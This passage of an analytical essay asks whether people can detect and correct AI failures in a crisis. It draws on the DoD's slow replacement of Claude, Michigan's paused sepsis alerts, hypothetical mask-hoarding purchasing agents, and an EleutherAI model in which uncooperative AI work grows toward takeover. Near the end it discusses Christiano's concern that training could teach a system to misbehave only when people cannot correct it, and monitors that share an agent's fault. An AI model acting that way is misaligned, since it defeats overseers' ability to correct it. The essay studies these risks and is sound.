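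Replacing a model is far slower than changing its instructions. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove safeguards it thought necessary to prevent mass surveillance and misuse in autonomous weapons. The department planned to remove all Anthropic products by the end of August. It missed that target because Claude was part of several systems, including a platform that sorts and analyzes intelligence. The department stopped using Claude only after eight months, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean report that cites the BBC for these details. It was trying to hurry, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, describes the move as a fast-tracked migration.

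An emergency stop would be faster than the eight-month transition. Claude had not malfunctioned, so the department could keep using it while preparing replacements. But after an emergency stop, an organization would have to work without the system until it had another one, which could take months.

### What agents in other industries would lack

At Michigan, staff could see the failure, people could work without the tool, and one committee could switch it off. All three conditions could be missing when an agent buys masks.

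Managers would have trouble seeing that their own hospital's agent was hoarding masks, because full stockrooms look like success. The nurses who run short work at other hospitals and have no authority over that agent. Even a manager who understands the problem has a reason to leave the agent alone, because if only one hospital stops hoarding, the others get its share of the masks. Somebody with power over the whole market would have to act. For example, a supplier could contain the hoarding by limiting every hospital to its usual order, even if nobody repaired or understood the agents.

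Switching a system off is also safe only if it leaves things in a tolerable state. If a hospital switches off its sepsis alerts, nurses go back to their ordinary rounds. But if a bank switches off lending agents that wrongly refuse credit to sound businesses, no business gets credit unless the bank still has staff who can assess loans, and it may have let them go years earlier. Power grids and delivery networks pose a similar problem because they have to keep running while people repair them. Stock trading is easier because exchanges can halt it, although a long halt would cause its own problems.

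Christiano expects these conditions to get worse as companies deploy more AI. In the world he describes, very few people understand the most important industries, and AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. He does not think this is necessarily bad, and his optimistic scenarios also include it. In the crisis scenario, a monitor might share the fault it is supposed to catch. For example, a monitor trained on the same purchasing records as the mask agent could also treat full stockrooms as a sign that all is well.

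People could keep much of Michigan's advantage if they paid for it. A hospital could have staff place the orders by hand one week a year, and a bank could keep enough loan officers to handle its most urgent cases, though the spending would look wasteful in years without a crisis. Christiano acknowledges that a large effort to reduce dependence on brittle machines might help, but warns that it could be very expensive.

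### Failures that people know about but have not fixed

In 2026, the research group EleutherAI published a model of AI oversight that separates noticing a failure from fixing it. The model covers AI systems that help build later ones, and the group used it to study whether people can contain "uncooperative" work, which makes future systems harder to oversee and correct. In the central estimate, the uncooperative share grows from 5% to about 25%. Slightly more pessimistic assumptions lead to a complete takeover, while modestly optimistic ones keep the share below 10%.

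The model sorts failures into those that people have documented but not fixed (b), those they have fixed (s) and those that escape detection (e). People fix documented failures at a rate ρ, while the growth of AI dilutes the existing stock of fixes:

s′ = ρb − s.

When the model reaches a steady state, s = ρb, so people have fixed ρ ÷ (1 + ρ) of all documented failures. EleutherAI's central value for ρ is 1.27, which gives 56%. If people detect half of all failures, the model's starting value, they have fixed only about 28% of all failures, detected or not.

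The model measures time by the growth of AI labor, which it projects will double 2.4 times a year. At that pace, the same figures imply that a documented failure goes unfixed for five to six months on average. EleutherAI says that many of the model's settings rest on weak evidence, so this is a rough guess, but it falls between Michigan's few weeks to pause a tool and the Pentagon's eight months to replace one.

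The model contains no sudden shock. A crisis would probably add failures that nobody had looked for, which would raise e. Doubling e would cut the detected share from one half to one third and the fixed share from 28% to 19%. A crisis would also occupy the people who fix failures, which would lower ρ. But the model concerns work that tends to reproduce itself in later AI systems, and a mask agent's hoarding does not, so Premise 4 could fail for the mask agents even if EleutherAI's central estimate is right.

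The model assumes that people never make the mistake of correcting well-behaved systems. Michigan's committee may have made that mistake. The simplification matters more in an emergency than in ordinary times, because frightened managers who switch off every agent they own would stop some that were doing good work and add to the disruption.

### Learning from the places hit first

The skeptic uses uneven timing against premise 3, but it may help even more against premise 4. Suppose a crisis reaches ten regions one month apart, and people need three months from the first failure to find a fix and share it. The first three regions suffer the failure without a fix, but the other seven have one by the time the crisis arrives. If finding and sharing the fix takes nine months, only the last region benefits. If the crisis reaches all ten regions within a few weeks, as the pandemic restrictions of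 March 2020 reached most countries, no region gets the fix in time.

The sepsis alerts suggest that sharing news of a failure can take much longer than fixing it. Singh said the rise in sepsis scores seems to have been common at hospitals around the country. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, but the letter by Finlayson and colleagues appeared in July 2021, 15 months after the pause, and the count of alerts at 24 hospitals appeared in November 2021, 19 months after it. Doctors at different hospitals also talk to each other, so the news may have spread before the journals published it. Still, Wong and colleagues mention a pause only at Michigan.

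Competing companies have less reason than hospitals to share what they learn about failures. A retailer that discovers why its ordering agent fails in a shortage gains an advantage by not telling its rivals. The model's developer is better placed to apply the lesson widely, because it can see complaints from many customers and change the model for all of them.

Christiano points out in his post that if people get good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would prepare them for a catastrophe. A hospital that corrects its agent in every bad flu season might conclude that it can reliably do so, although it has never had to correct the agent while its suppliers and staff were also in trouble.

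### Repairs that do harm

A hurried repair can make a system worse. The hospital network that lost accuracy after an early update may be an example. OpenAI's sycophantic model resulted from several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. It passed the company's usual tests in ordinary conditions, and an emergency fix would probably get less testing.

Retraining can also teach the wrong lesson. If developers penalize the mask agent for every large order it placed during the pandemic, it might learn to keep stockrooms nearly empty. That new proxy goal would suit the present shortage but fail in the next surge. Christiano describes a worse possibility for strategic systems. Punishing a small, visible failure might teach a system to misbehave only when people can't correct it afterward. He says it is unclear whether training would produce this or good behavior.

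Finlayson and colleagues suggest that hospitals bringing a model into a new setting first run it silently, without showing its output to clinicians. Staff could test a repaired agent the same way, letting it draft orders for a week while they compared the drafts with what the wards needed and placed the real orders themselves. That would catch many bad repairs, but it requires a spare week and people who still know how to buy masks.
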